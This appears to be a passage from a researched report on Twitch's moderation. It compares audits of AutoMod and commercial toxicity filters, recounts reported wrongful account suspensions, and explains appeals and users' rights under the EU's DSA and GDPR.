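Shukla and colleagues also did not test AutoMod's separate filters for bullying and aggression. Those filters would most likely handle a crude remark at a friend's expense, the kind of message that most complaints about jokes involve. In the sample that Fuchs and colleagues studied, bullying was the main offence in 61% of the toxic messages and discrimination in 12%.

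People and software also often disagree about what counts as bullying. Three game researchers sorted a small sample of toxic messages by type, and Fuchs and colleagues compared their choices with the language model's. In 30.6% of the disagreements, the model had labeled a message bullying when the person considered it only swearing. The three researchers did not agree well with each other either, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If game researchers can't agree on what counts as bullying with ten seconds of chat in front of them, auditors of AutoMod's bullying filter would have trouble deciding which flags were wrong.

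The audit was also limited to English text, and it sent messages one by one instead of as part of a dialogue. None of its collections came from Twitch, so they presumably contain few of the emotes that Ansari and colleagues found useful for detecting toxic messages. In 2023, USC Viterbi pointed out a similar mismatch in existing moderation models, which had learned from platforms that aren't live, such as Facebook and Twitter.

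The results describe AutoMod as it was in January 2025. Shukla and colleagues sent their findings to Twitch before publication. Twitch does not appear to have replied publicly, and it may have changed the software since.

### How AutoMod compares with commercial filters

A second audit from 2025 found similar faults in comparable filters from other companies. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as Perspective API. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using SBIC, ToxiGen and two other collections of comments. They repeated the main tests after a few months and got consistent results.

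Both teams used SBIC, which allows a rough comparison.

| Filter | Hateful SBIC posts caught | Harmless SBIC posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google Natural Language | 78% | 50% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 75% | 13% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 58% | 32% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 47% | 9% |
| Perspective API | 45% | 22% |
| AutoMod, in the audit by Shukla and colleagues | 19% | 9% |

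The results suggest that AutoMod was a weaker classifier of hate speech, and not just a more lenient one. A more lenient filter would catch less hate but also wrongly flag fewer harmless posts. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged the same share of harmless posts as AutoMod and caught more than twice as much hate. On ToxiGen, Perspective API caught 25% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the others, while AutoMod caught 7% and wrongly flagged 2%. These differences are large enough to be informative, although the two teams drew different samples and had different rules for what counted as hateful, so small differences would mean little.

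The commercial services' error rates also depended heavily on the messages in the test. Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless comments in one collection and 44% in another. Customers can therefore learn very little from a single advertised accuracy figure about how a filter will behave in a particular streamer's chat.

To find out which words caused the mistakes, Hartmann and colleagues then took sentences that mentioned a group of people and changed only the group's name, for instance from a majority to a minority, using 34 pairs of words. In most cases the minority's name raised the score for hate. The effect was largest for "gay", which raised the score by 0.24 on average. With a threshold of 0.5, that increase would be enough to flag a harmless sentence that had scored 0.3. Amazon's service showed the strongest bias overall in this test, mainly against words for Muslims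 and Jews. In a separate test of accuracy by group, Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless.

The team also read a sample of 928 supposed false positives. Many were plain descriptions of a group or replies that challenged someone else's hate speech. But the team judged that 2% to 13%, depending on the service, really were hateful, and was unsure about another 9% to 17%. Part of a filter's apparent error rate therefore comes from mistaken or debatable labels in the test collection. The same must be true of the AutoMod audit, which used two of the same collections.

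Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective API, advises against automated moderation without human oversight. Hartmann and colleagues agree, but they warn that moderators may trust a score too readily. A reviewer with little time may confirm a filter's mistake because the message is already marked as hateful.

### Audits from 2026

As Perspective API is phased out, platforms are turning to language models that receive the rules as written instructions. Because these models can read a policy, they should handle exceptions better, such as the one for people who use a slur about themselves with pride. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned had labelled each post, and the study compared their labels with the judgements of eight language models, four built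 for moderation and four for general use.

No model reliably agreed with the community members, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Chance and Chang conclude that better definitions can't replace judgement about the particular situation.

The community members assumed that a post's author belonged to the group, which a filter usually can't tell from the text, and this may explain some of the disagreement. The models were also fairly old or small by 2026 standards (GPT-4o was the best known), so the study is weak evidence of what the newest ones can do. The results do suggest that a platform can't fix its filter's handling of friendly slurs just by adding a paragraph to the rules.

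The closest recent study of live chat concerns Roblox, a gaming platform with many child users. Its filter replaces suspect words with hash signs before other players see a message. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) collected about two million lines of chat from 336 hours of public play in four games. The filter had masked at least part of 88,273 lines, or 4.3%. A language model then flagged conversations that still seemed unsafe, and the researchers confirmed 322 of the 440 they checked, including cases of bullying, threats and grooming. They found that the filter stopped isolated explicit terms but missed harm that developed over several messages, much as AutoMod missed hate that contained no slur.

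Kaushik and Hasan's method can't show how often Roblox masks harmless messages, because their recordings contain only hash signs where the masked words were. Measuring wrongful blocks requires the original text, which is why Shukla and colleagues sent their own messages to the chat. Kaushik and Hasan had good reason not to do this in public games full of children.

Neither method shows whether a person reviewed a decision before it took effect. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examines this question on Bluesky, a social network that records its moderation decisions in a public log. It uses the log to estimate how much of the moderation is automated and how much human oversight it receives, as well as the system's precision and recall. Bluesky's posts are not live chat, but the approach would work for any platform that publishes such a log.

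## Reported cases of streamers and chatters losing accounts

Twitch rarely explains suspensions publicly, so most public information about individual cases comes from the people who lost their accounts. The relevant details in each case are what triggered the penalty, whether it was a chat message, what suggests that no person reviewed it first, how long the account was suspended, and how it was restored. Some of these details are missing, and many rely on the account holder's word. All the cases are from Twitch, so they can't be used to compare it with Kick, TikTok LIVE or YouTube Live.

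Users disputed how Twitch treated jokes well before they suspected that AI was involved. Fortune (2018) reported that Twitch suspended the streamer Destiny for seven days in January 2018 for threatening another streamer, and that his fans said the threats were a joke.

### The allegation of a hidden AI system

The best-known complaint about AI was posted by a user called Cragsand on a Twitch user forum. Taylor quotes Cragsand as writing that chatters could now lose their accounts over mature jokes "completely without any human intervention that requires context". The streamer PaymoneyWubby read the post aloud on stream and called it "a real problem".

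Cragsand distinguished the alleged system from the ordinary AutoMod, saying that it worked unseen in every channel and permanently suspended people for chat messages about self-harm, threats of violence, protected groups or sexual advances. As evidence, Cragsand cited Twitch's 2022 announcement that it had bought Spirit AI. The purchase may have given Twitch software capable of what Cragsand described, but it doesn't show that Twitch let the software suspend accounts. The subjects of the messages are also weak evidence, because Twitch's rules restrict all four and staff enforcing them by hand would suspend people for the same remarks.

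The passages Taylor quotes include no details an outsider could check, such as a suspended chatter's name or the text of a message. Another user wrote that the number of false bans in the previous week and a half had been "insane". A new system, rule or team of reviewers could cause a sudden rise, but one user's impression can't establish that false bans had increased.

Shukla and colleagues later suspected that a pre-filter was in use, which lends some indirect support to part of the allegation, but their audit did not link the pre-filter to lost accounts.

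In December 2023 the streamer Roflgator made a similar complaint to Dan Clancy, Twitch's chief executive, who had joined him on a live stream. Roflgator makes his videos in VRChat, a virtual world where people meet as animated characters. He told Clancy that Twitch had suspended people in his community, some for two weeks and others indefinitely, after they joked with a streamer who took no offence. Sportskeeda reports that Roflgator blamed a "chat AI moderating system" and that Clancy denied that AI suspends anyone.

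A streamer is a good witness to whether a joke gave offence, but Roflgator knew no more than other outsiders about what happened inside Twitch. He may have heard of some suspensions only from the suspended users, who had good reason to make their remarks sound milder. He proposed giving the streamer a say in whether a remark was acceptable. That would help with insults aimed at the streamer, but it would work less well for remarks about other people, since a streamer who shares a viewer's prejudices would be a poor judge of those remarks.

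### Jokes about being under 13

In 2021, Philip "ChipSa" Graham, a streamer and former professional Overwatch player, warned that typing "I'm 11" in chat could get an account suspended and that the owner would struggle to recover it. Dexerto traced the problem to stock jokes that people paste into chat, including one about being 11 and having an essay due tomorrow.

Later that year the same thing happened to a chat bot called Limebot221. Its developer explained in *Chat bot banned from being "underage"* that the bot listened to a stream and typed what it heard into the chat. On Saturday 20 November (the weekday fits 2021), a streamer joked aloud about being 12 years old, and the bot typed the sentence out. Twitch permanently suspended the bot a few minutes later. The streamer kept their own account and apologised to the developer, who got only generic refusals from Twitch's support staff.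 The thread closed with no record of whether Twitch restored the bot's account.

This case is the closest to a controlled comparison in any of the reports. The streamer said a sentence aloud and the bot typed the same sentence in chat within moments, but only the typed version brought a penalty. The decision therefore probably started from the chat log, which software can search far more easily than speech. But a viewer could also have reported the bot. And if the streamer was on camera, people could see that the streamer was not 12, but they had no such evidence about the bot's account.

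GAMINGbible's *Twitch Is Banning Users Without Warning For The Same Dumb Joke* reports that in January 2022 a streamer called Toastie warned her viewers that "there's a bot on Twitch that'll just ban you" for typing "I am 12". A viewer immediately typed exactly that, and Toastie said that all it took was for someone to send in a report. Twitch indefinitely suspended the viewer about five minutes later.

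Toastie gave two different explanations in one short exchange, and the timing fits both. Five minutes feels too fast for a person, but a Twitch staff member could have closed the account by hand if staff answered reports nearly as quickly in 2022 as the company says they did in 2025.

Spirit AI's software probably did not cause the 2021 suspensions, because Twitch did not finish buying the company until 2022. A short list of phrases would have been enough to catch "I'm 12" without any machine learning.

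Reviewers who knew more about the context might not have saved these accounts either. Twitch's rule makes no exception for jokes, so a conscientious reviewer who had read the whole chat could still have closed the viewer's account under the written policy. Limebot221 is a better example of a penalty that nobody thought about, because anyone who had looked at what the bot did would have seen that no child was using it.

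### Streamers who joked in chat

Some of the people who lost accounts over chat messages were streamers themselves, but they were typing as guests in someone else's channel.

In May 2022, Benjamin "DrLupo" Lupo, a streamer who had moved his broadcasts to YouTube, typed "Sit on my face" in the Twitch chat of fellow streamer Tyler "Ninja" Blevins. Twitch suspended him for seven days for an "unsolicited sexual advance" but lifted the suspension within hours, according to MeinMMO's *Streamer cracks a dumb joke in his friend's Twitch chat*. Blevins's wife then typed the same sentence in the chat and asked on Twitter whether she was allowed to say it. MeinMMO mentions no penalty for her. If she received none, that is weak evidence that Lupo's suspension did not come from a filter that reacts to wording alone, although the publicity may have led Twitch's staff to watch the chat by then.

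The streamer Skumnut lost much more over a joke that was easier to explain. In November 2022, he had just finished God of War Ragnarök using only kicks, after a week of streaming almost ten hours a day. He then typed "I will kick you to death" in the chat of a friend, Megawastaken, who was live. Megawastaken laughed and told his audience that the message was probably a reference to the kick-only run. Twitch suspended Skumnut indefinitely. Sportskeeda's *Who is skumnut?* describes his own video about the affair, which includes a clip of the message and Megawastaken's reaction.

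Anyone who had watched a few seconds of that stream would have heard the explanation, so whoever or whatever made the decision either had only the message or ignored the rest. The second is quite possible, because Twitch's zero-tolerance rule on threats applies even to a first offence. Skumnut appealed, and by his account his friend also wrote to Twitch to confirm that it was a joke. MeinMMO's *Twitch permanently banned a streamer for a very bad joke* reports that Twitch still rejected the appeal. Unless nobody read the appeal, Twitch had the context by then. A person applying an inflexible rule explains the refusal at least as well as software does.

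Twitch's email to Skumnut mentioned earlier violations. He said he had never heard of any, and published a screenshot of his inbox showing no warnings. The screenshot doesn't settle the dispute because it would not show deleted emails. A prior record would mean that Twitch had more to consider than a single joke.

Skumnut got his account back on 24 October 2023, after more than eleven months. He credited a fellow streamer, MattApocalypse, who had raised the case with staff at Twitch's convention in Las Vegas. The reinstatement may have been clemency rather than the correction of a mistake. MeinMMO's *Twitch banned a streamer for a joke* notes that Clancy had suggested the month before that permanently suspended streamers might get a second chance, and that Twitch had recently reinstated another well-known streamer, IShowSpeed.

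The case of Asylix, who streams the game Fall Guys, comes closer to an admission of error. Twitch suspended him for seven days for "sexual content" and denied his appeal. The only cause he could think of was that he had teased his viewers with a fake link to OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for pornography. His posts about the suspension reached Clancy, who spoke to him and lifted it six days in. Gwilliam reports in *Twitch CEO intervenes after joke gets streamer banned for 6 days* that Clancy also removed the violation from the account's record, which leniency alone would not have required. But Asylix was guessing that the link triggered the suspension, and the article doesn't include an explanation from Twitch of what went wrong.

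### Suspensions for alleged fraud

The strongest signs of automatic action come from suspensions that had nothing to do with chat. In *MAX SEVERITY*, LegumeAbi describes losing a Twitch account on 13 February 2026 after five years of streaming without a warning. Twitch cited fraud in its email. It quickly rejected an appeal with no real explanation, and LegumeAbi believes software made that decision. After a further support request, Twitch instead said that LegumeAbi had used the account to evade the suspension of cayberspace, a second channel LegumeAbi had opened about a week before.

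Email headers showed that the suspension notice for cayberspace was sent two seconds before the one for the main account. LegumeAbi concluded that the new channel had set off a system that closed every linked account "without any human ever looking at it".

Almost certainly, nobody reviewed the second account, since no reviewer could open an account, read its history and judge it in two seconds. The first account is less certain, because a staff member might have decided that cayberspace looked fraudulent and pressed a button that also closed everything connected to it. Either way, LegumeAbi lost a five-year-old channel because of a mistake about a week-old one. Twitch restored both on 5 March, twenty days later, without sending any message. By then LegumeAbi had tried support tickets, a request for personal data and a complaint to a dispute-settlement body, and does not know which of them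 worked.

While looking for help, LegumeAbi found a YouTube video by another streamer, NoxyNaps, who had waited nearly eight weeks to get an account back. LegumeAbi describes the two experiences as the same and found similar cases in the video's comments.

The YouTube creator Jill Bearup opened a Twitch account as a fallback when YouTube stopped paying her for advertising, but she barely used it and forgot about it when the payments resumed. By April 2025 Twitch had permanently closed the account for fraud in purchases or payouts, although she had not logged in and had never added payment details. Freezenet's *YouTuber, JillBearUp, Shows Why Strong Privacy Laws Are Important*, which retells the story from her videos, says that Twitch rejected her appeal after two days, telling her that it had carried out a "careful and extensive review" and found her claims "unsubstantiated".

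An almost empty account seems to offer little for an extensive review to examine. Twitch reopened the account within five hours of her asking for the data it held on her. The files she downloaded were mostly empty and did not explain the suspension. Twitch may have realised its mistake, or it may have reopened the account only because she needed access to download the data.

On 20 December 2024, Twitch suspended MOTHERv3 for fraud. She is a VTuber, a streamer who appears on screen as an animated character, and she had about 107,000 followers. Twitch's notice said it had acted "based on a review of your activity or content", which could mean a review by a person or by a program. Sportskeeda's *VTuber MOTHERv3 banned on Twitch for engaging in "fraudulent activity"* quotes the notice from her screenshot. She said that Twitch rejected her appeal within minutes and that she filed more than 50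 support tickets over the next month, including a request to deal with a human being. Dexerto's *VTuber sics legal team on Twitch after platform mistakenly bans her* reports that the suspension ended within seven days of her lawyers getting involved.

One VTuber suspected that a viewer had bought something on her channel and then reversed the charge, although her bank told her the purchases had cleared. Passionfruit's *Vtubers Get Twitch Conned* describes several other VTubers who reported suspensions around one weekend in 2024 and attributed them to donations they had received. When several similar accounts close at about the same time for the same reason, a rule in the payments software is a likely explanation. Streamers can do little to prevent this because they do not choose who sends them money.

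In July 2025 Twitch briefly suspended Jynxzi, a streamer with more than 7.5 million followers, after someone hacked his account, according to The Express Tribune's *Jynxzi's Twitch account hacked and briefly banned before quick recovery*. Closing a stolen account quickly protects both its owner and the audience, so a company could reasonably automate penalties for suspicious payments and logins while having its staff judge jokes. Automation in the fraud cases is therefore poor evidence that software also suspends people for chat messages.

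### Suspensions over streams and viewers' messages

John "Swifty" Pyle had streamed on Twitch for 14 years when he lost his account on 5 January 2026. He attributed the suspension to streams he had made while delivering food, a job he took because advertising income is low in January and February. He had seen others stream their deliveries and assumed that Twitch allowed it. His wife was at home with a two-week-old baby, and most of the family's income came from Twitch, so he set up an online fundraiser that collected nearly $9,000 within hours. Larger streamers drew attention to the case, and Twitch restored the account the same day, according to Distractify's *Swifty's Twitch Ban Lasted Only Hours Before His Account Was Restored* (2026). The quick return suggests that a second review went in his favor, but it doesn't show who, if anyone, reviewed the case before the suspension.

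Twitch suspended the VTuber Tobs for 30 days in May 2025 but lifted the suspension the same day. It emailed her that it had reviewed her video and was concerned about her, and urged her to seek support if she felt unsafe. MeinMMO's *Twitch bans streamer, strips her livelihood* reports that another streamer, fallenshadow, received a very similar message. Her 30-day suspension under the rule on self-harm lasted about 40 hours. Both suspensions seem to have started with something in a video.

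Streamers can also lose their accounts over what their viewers post. In early 2021, Twitch permanently suspended Chris "AirsoftPhatty" LaFon, who had about 150 viewers at a time, for leaving hateful content unmoderated. Twitch's notice listed three possible violations without specifying which applied to him: hateful messages that viewers had paid to have read aloud, abuse they had typed in chat, or hateful videos they had submitted. LaFon guessed that it was the chat and asked on Twitter for help moderating it. Mein-MMO also reported that ZombieDoll, who had nearly 30,000 followers, had lost her channel for the same reason. Neither streamer had returned when the article was published.

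Twitch has also penalized streamers for how they displayed chat rather than for what anyone wrote in it. According to WIN.gg, before Twitch let streamers show chats from several services together on screen, it warned people for doing so, and some said it had suspended them.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Chat text? | Signs that no person looked | Time closed | How it came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
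| AirsoftPhatty, early 2021 | Hateful content from viewers | Perhaps, but not his own | Notice listed three possible offences | Unknown | Unknown |
| Limebot221, November 2021 | "I'm 12 years old" | Yes | Suspension within minutes, generic replies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Viewer of Toastie, January 2022 | "I am 12" | Yes | Suspension after about five minutes | Unknown | Unknown |
| DrLupo, May 2022 | Sexual joke to Ninja | Yes | Joking context made no difference | A few hours | Unexplained |
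| Skumnut, November 2022 | "I will kick you to death" | Yes | Friend's explanation on stream made no difference | Over 11 months | Friend spoke to Twitch staff |
| Roflgator's community, by December 2023 | Jokes with a streamer | Yes | Streamer had taken no offence | Two weeks to indefinite | Unknown |
| Asylix, about 2024 | Perhaps a fake link | Perhaps | None beyond the apparent mistake | Six days | Chief executive stepped in |
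| MOTHERv3, December 2024 | Alleged fraud | No | Appeal refused within minutes | About a month | Lawyers stepped in |
| Jill Bearup, by April 2025 | Alleged fraud | No | Account was dormant | At least two days | Reopened within five hours of a data request |
| Tobs, May 2025 | Apparently a video | No | None; Twitch said it had reviewed the video | Under a day | Unexplained |
| Swifty, January 2026 | Food-delivery streams, by his account | No | None beyond the quick reversal | A few hours | Public attention |
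| NoxyNaps, by early 2026 | Alleged fraud, as LegumeAbi tells it | No | Same pattern as LegumeAbi's case | Nearly eight weeks | Unknown |
| LegumeAbi, February 2026 | Alleged fraud, then alleged evasion | No | Two accounts closed two seconds apart | 20 days | Unexplained |

Everyone in the table who clearly lost an account over their own chat message was acting as a chatter at the time, even DrLupo and Skumnut. Streamers who got into trouble over their own channels mostly did so for other reasons, such as payments, videos or their viewers' actions, though Asylix may be an exception. The cases with the best evidence of automatic action are therefore different from the ones Cragsand and Roflgator complained about. Citing LegumeAbi's two-second gap as proof that software suspends people for jokes combines two separate complaints.

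### Software, hurried staff, false reports or an undisclosed reason

In the chat cases, either software acting alone or a hurried human reviewer would explain the speed of the age suspensions and the failure to notice that DrLupo and Skumnut were joking. A staff member who sees only the line "I will kick you to death" and has a few seconds to decide has no more context than a classifier would.

On 21 May 2026 Twitch restored Destiny's channel, which it had closed more than four years earlier, then suspended it again (13 minutes later, according to MeinMMO). Clancy blamed human error, according to NDTV Sports' *Destiny Twitch Controversy* (2026). Because that mistake favoured the account holder, it shows only that Twitch's staff can wrongly change an account's status. This makes human error a reasonable explanation for a wrongful suspension, but doesn't establish it in any particular case.

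Many users prefer a third explanation, mass reporting, in which a group, or one person with several accounts, repeatedly reports someone to get them suspended. A small streamer called At_Tar_Ras was suspended for 14 days after one viewer did this. TheGamer reports that the viewer had been following him into his games uninvited and retaliated when At_Tar_Ras blocked him. In December 2023, after Twitch briefly relaxed its rules on nudity in art, several artists lost accounts despite following the new rules. Sportskeeda's *They're being reviewed* attributes the suspensions to inaccurate reports, and says that Twitch's chief executive, Clancy, called them unintentional and promised to put them right. His admission makes this case better evidence than most.

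In other cases, the account holder's belief in mass reporting is weaker evidence that reports led Twitch to act. According to Sportskeeda, Tobs said that fans of the streamer Forsen had reported her because they resented her streaming in the same game category as they did. But Twitch's email was about her wellbeing, which has no obvious connection with that quarrel. The fans may well have reported her, but Twitch may have acted on something else.

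False reports can also target content that looks like a real violation. Clara "Keffals" Sorrenti, a trans streamer, made a preview image for a planned broadcast about abuse, listing slurs people had used against her. She said users mass-reported her, and Twitch suspended her for 28 days. According to PC Gamer's *Trans Twitch streamer claims she was banned for showing examples of abuse*, the image technically broke the rule on slurs. But Twitch's current rules let people quote a slur to denounce it, and a reviewer who saw only the image, before the broadcast, could easily have missed that purpose.

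Mass reporting explains how a case reaches Twitch, but not who decides it. Software might suspend an account after a certain number of reports, or a tired reviewer might assume that so many complaints must have some basis. In March 2025, Twitch suspended the YouTube creator Ethan Klein for a month, then lifted the suspension the same day. A Reddit user quoted by Sportskeeda guessed, without giving evidence, that mass reports had reached a bot "with no human oversight".

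Finally, Twitch may have had a good reason it did not make public. PC Gamer's *Twitch's zero-explanation bans continue to baffle streamers, this time a popular VTuber* points out that the company's silence means it never has to defend its decisions. It also means account holders can give their own version with little fear of contradiction. The streamer Adin Ross said Twitch had suspended him for no reason. Twitch did reply in his case, saying he had left racist and antisemitic messages in an unmoderated chat.

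An undisclosed offence is unlikely to explain the suspensions of Asylix, whose record Clancy cleared, and Bearup, whose account had hardly any activity. It could explain those of Skumnut, because Twitch mentioned earlier violations, and of the unnamed viewers in Roflgator's community. For most of the chat cases, then, outsiders can't tell whether a program suspended the account or a person did so after glancing at one line of text. LegumeAbi's second account is the only one in the table for which a human decision on that particular account seems nearly impossible.

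### How often it happens, and to whom

These cases show that Twitch closes some accounts by mistake and that the mistakes can be expensive. MOTHERv3 said she usually earns more in December than in all the summer months combined. Her followers told her that Twitch was still charging them for subscriptions to a channel they could not watch. The suspension hurt Skumnut less, because he had only about 10,000 followers on Twitch and passed 200,000 subscribers on YouTube while he was suspended.

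But a collection of stories can't give an error rate, because it doesn't show what share of mistakes was covered. Suppose that writers had covered twelve wrongful penalties in five years, and that Twitch took 1.8 million enforcement actions in each of those years, as it did in 2020. Twitch would have been wrong about once in 750,000 actions if they covered every mistake, but about once in 75 if they covered one mistake in 10,000.

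The people in such reports are also unusual, because journalists write about streamers with an audience, and someone who knows they deserved a suspension is less likely to publicise it. This also affects the evidence on how long accounts stay closed. Swifty had well-known streamers to speak up for him, Skumnut had a friend who went to Las Vegas, and MOTHERv3 could pay for lawyers. It is not known whether any accounts reopened for the chatters in Toastie's and Roflgator's communities, whose position is closest to that of an ordinary viewer.

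## How suspensions are appealed and what reversals show

Anyone who loses a Twitch account can appeal to Twitch, and users in the European Union can also take the case to an independent body. Stories about individual suspensions can't give an error rate, and the share of appeals that succeed is a poor substitute for one, because many people never appeal and accounts also come back for reasons other than a mistake.

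### Twitch's own procedure

An appeal starts from the notice that Twitch emails to the account holder. Asylix could only guess which of his actions had led to his suspension, and LaFon's notice listed three possible offences. Dexerto's *Twitch is finally telling streamers exactly why they're banned in massive change* reported that Twitch had announced at its September 2024 convention that it would explain suspensions in more detail. According to GadgetBlog's *Twitch will do a better job of telling rulebreakers why their accounts* (2024), Twitch would soon include the chat excerpt behind a suspension in the email and in its appeals portal, and would later add clips from streams.

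The excerpt helps someone suspended over a joke, because they can't explain a remark they don't remember making. But it shows only which words Twitch objected to, not how much of the conversation anyone at Twitch had read.

These excerpts differ from Enforcement Notes, which Twitch introduced a month later. Dragomir explains in Net Influencer that the notes clarify how the rules apply to new trends. They are general examples for everyone. Under one note, a streamer may listen to chat messages read aloud while driving but may not read them for long periods.

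Twitch considers only appeals submitted through its appeals portal, which it launched in 2022. According to Dot Esports, the user logs in, confirms a username, email address and phone number, picks a penalty from a list of those open to appeal, and explains in a text box why it was wrong. The portal then shows the appeal's progress. Reported response times vary. MOTHERv3 said she got her refusal within minutes, while Jill Bearup waited two days.

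Twitch accepts claims of error "regardless of the nature of the violation", according to a passage quoted by Sportskeeda. However, the Twitch guidelines bar appeals for some particularly serious offences committed outside the service. That exception should not affect anyone suspended over a joke in chat.

Twitch's advice on what to write is more of a problem for such a person. The company says successful appeals usually include "remorse, taking responsibility, or additional context" that shows an error. A viewer who did nothing wrong can offer only context, and an apology for a harmless joke could read as a confession. The advice also suggests that Twitch sometimes accepts an appeal because the user is sorry, even though it still thinks the penalty was right.

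If Twitch refuses the appeal, a temporary suspension stays in place until it expires. Someone with an indefinite suspension can request reinstatement after six months, and must wait another six months after each refusal, according to Creator Handbook's *Twitch is giving some permanently banned streamers their accounts back*. Twitch treats this request separately from a claim of error, so a person can get an account back without Twitch admitting a mistake.

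Passing a Twitch quiz can shorten a penalty but doesn't overturn it. Twitch gave users a single attempt at each quiz and at first limited the pilot to its Partners, a select group of streamers, which left out most ordinary chatters.

### When the first refusal decides nothing

The portal works less smoothly for fraud suspensions. A few minutes after LegumeAbi appealed, Twitch sent an email pointing to a different form, under "Payout Suspension" in its Help Center. LegumeAbi could not find that category. The closest alternative led back to the portal, and by then Twitch had rejected the appeal. LegumeAbi eventually got a reply by filing a ticket under "Other", but it gave a new reason for the suspension.

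LegumeAbi concluded that Twitch automatically rejects every first appeal of this kind, and that the rejection lets the user reach the team that handles fraud. The email about a second form and the speed of MOTHERv3's refusal make this plausible, but two cases can't establish that it is standard procedure. If it is, Twitch would be counting some appeals as rejected that nobody had considered, and its figures would make the original suspensions look better founded than they were.

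LegumeAbi also appealed only for the main account and not for cayberspace, the newer channel whose suspension LegumeAbi had allegedly evaded. Other people with linked accounts could easily make the same mistake. A reviewer could have read the appeal carefully and still refused it, because the cayberspace suspension behind the evasion charge was still in force.

Two law firms each estimated about €1,000 for a simple letter to Twitch. LegumeAbi instead sent a support ticket that said the tax deadline was near and invoked a right to human review, and got the accounts back 24 hours later. The ticket may have prompted the reversal, but a settlement body had also complained to Twitch on LegumeAbi's behalf by then.

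### What European law adds

Two European laws give users rights that Twitch's own procedure does not. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online platforms moderate content, and Esports Legal News (2025) names Twitch among the services the DSA covers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates how organisations use personal data. Twitch states in its March 2026 filing that it is not a very large online service, a category with extra duties under the DSA. The rights in the table do not depend on that category.

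| Right | What the user can expect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons (DSA, Article 17) | A clear and specific explanation, including any use of automated means in the decision | Arrives with the penalty, not before it |
| Internal complaint (DSA, Article 20) | A free review by the platform, which qualified staff must supervise and software alone may not decide | The user has to complain; the platform must allow at least six months |
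| Out-of-court settlement (DSA, Article 21) | A review by a certified independent body | The platform may reject the result |
| Access to data (GDPR, Article 15) | A copy of the user's personal data, and meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that fall under Article 22 | The company normally has a month to reply, and longer in complex cases |
| Automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Protection from decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects | Exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent |

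The DSA guarantees human involvement only on appeal. Under Articles 17 and 20, a platform may let software suspend an account if it explains the decision and involves qualified staff when the user complains. If Twitch's software rejected LegumeAbi's first appeal by itself, that would be hard to reconcile with Article 20, unless Twitch could show that the missing payout form was the real complaint procedure.

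Of these rights, Article 17 is the most useful for finding out whether a person or software made the original decision. A notice that complies with it should disclose whether the platform used automated means to make the decision and whether software found the content. A platform can use software to find a message and still have a person decide about the account, so the user has to check both disclosures.

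Article 22 of the GDPR comes closer to requiring review before a penalty, but its exceptions weaken it. A company may rely on software alone if the decision is necessary for its contract with the user. It must then let the user give their side, contest the decision and have a person intervene, but all of this can happen after the account is suspended. The article also covers only decisions with a significant effect, which a streamer who loses their income can show much more easily than a viewer who can't chat for a day.

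Courts in Amsterdam have applied Article 22 to restrictions on people's accounts. In April 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud, because it considered the human involvement in those decisions little more than symbolic. In July 2024 the District Court applied the article to X, formerly Twitter, which had made a Dutch researcher's account harder to find without telling him. Neither case involved live chat, but the Uber ruling suggests that a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes, as staff may do if they have only seconds for each case.

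LegumeAbi warns that Twitch can take 30 days or more to respond to a data-access request. The files may contain no explanation, as Bearup found, but her account was reopened so soon after her request that asking may still be worthwhile.

### Taking a case to an outside body

Article 21 of the DSA lets a user take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counts nine such bodies in eight EU countries. They must be impartial, and they charge users nothing or a nominal fee. Hughes (2026) explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith but need not follow their decisions. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, so he has an interest in the system's success. LegumeAbi used another, ADROIT, and recommends this route over all others because it is free.

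Users keep the right to go to court at any time, according to *How can I dispute a platform decision?*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A copy of Twitch's terms at ConductAtlas indicates that consumers in the EU, the United Kingdom and Switzerland can bring a dispute before a civil court where they live.

Twitch states in its *Impressum*, the legal notice on its website, that it takes no part in proceedings before consumer arbitration bodies in Germany and Austria. This might put off users there, but those bodies belong to a separate, older system, and the statement does not release Twitch from its duties towards bodies certified under Article 21.

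Kick, a rival streaming service, describes a similar process in which users appeal by email and those in the EU can then go to a certified settlement body.

Users elsewhere can appeal through Twitch's portal, but they can't use Article 21. People in the United Kingdom can still request their data because the country kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. Twitch's *eSafety's role under the Online Safety Act* explains that Australians, and no other users, can ask Twitch to reconsider its decision on a report they filed about someone else. This right doesn't help users who have lost their own accounts.

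### What the European figures count

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives the largest figure on appeals. Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

The number covers decisions of every kind, from a single deleted comment to a closed account, and the Commission gives no separate figure for suspensions or for Twitch. A few very large social networks could account for most of it. Platforms may also reverse comment deletions far more or far less readily than suspensions for fraud.

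Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) includes figures specifically on suspensions and covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not Twitch. In each case the Centre asks the platform for the disputed content, which for a suspension is the last item said to have broken the rules. Its staff then judge whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour without anyone examining the content.

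Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre made 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 were defaults. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. If defaults are counted as wins for users, users won 88% of all decisions.

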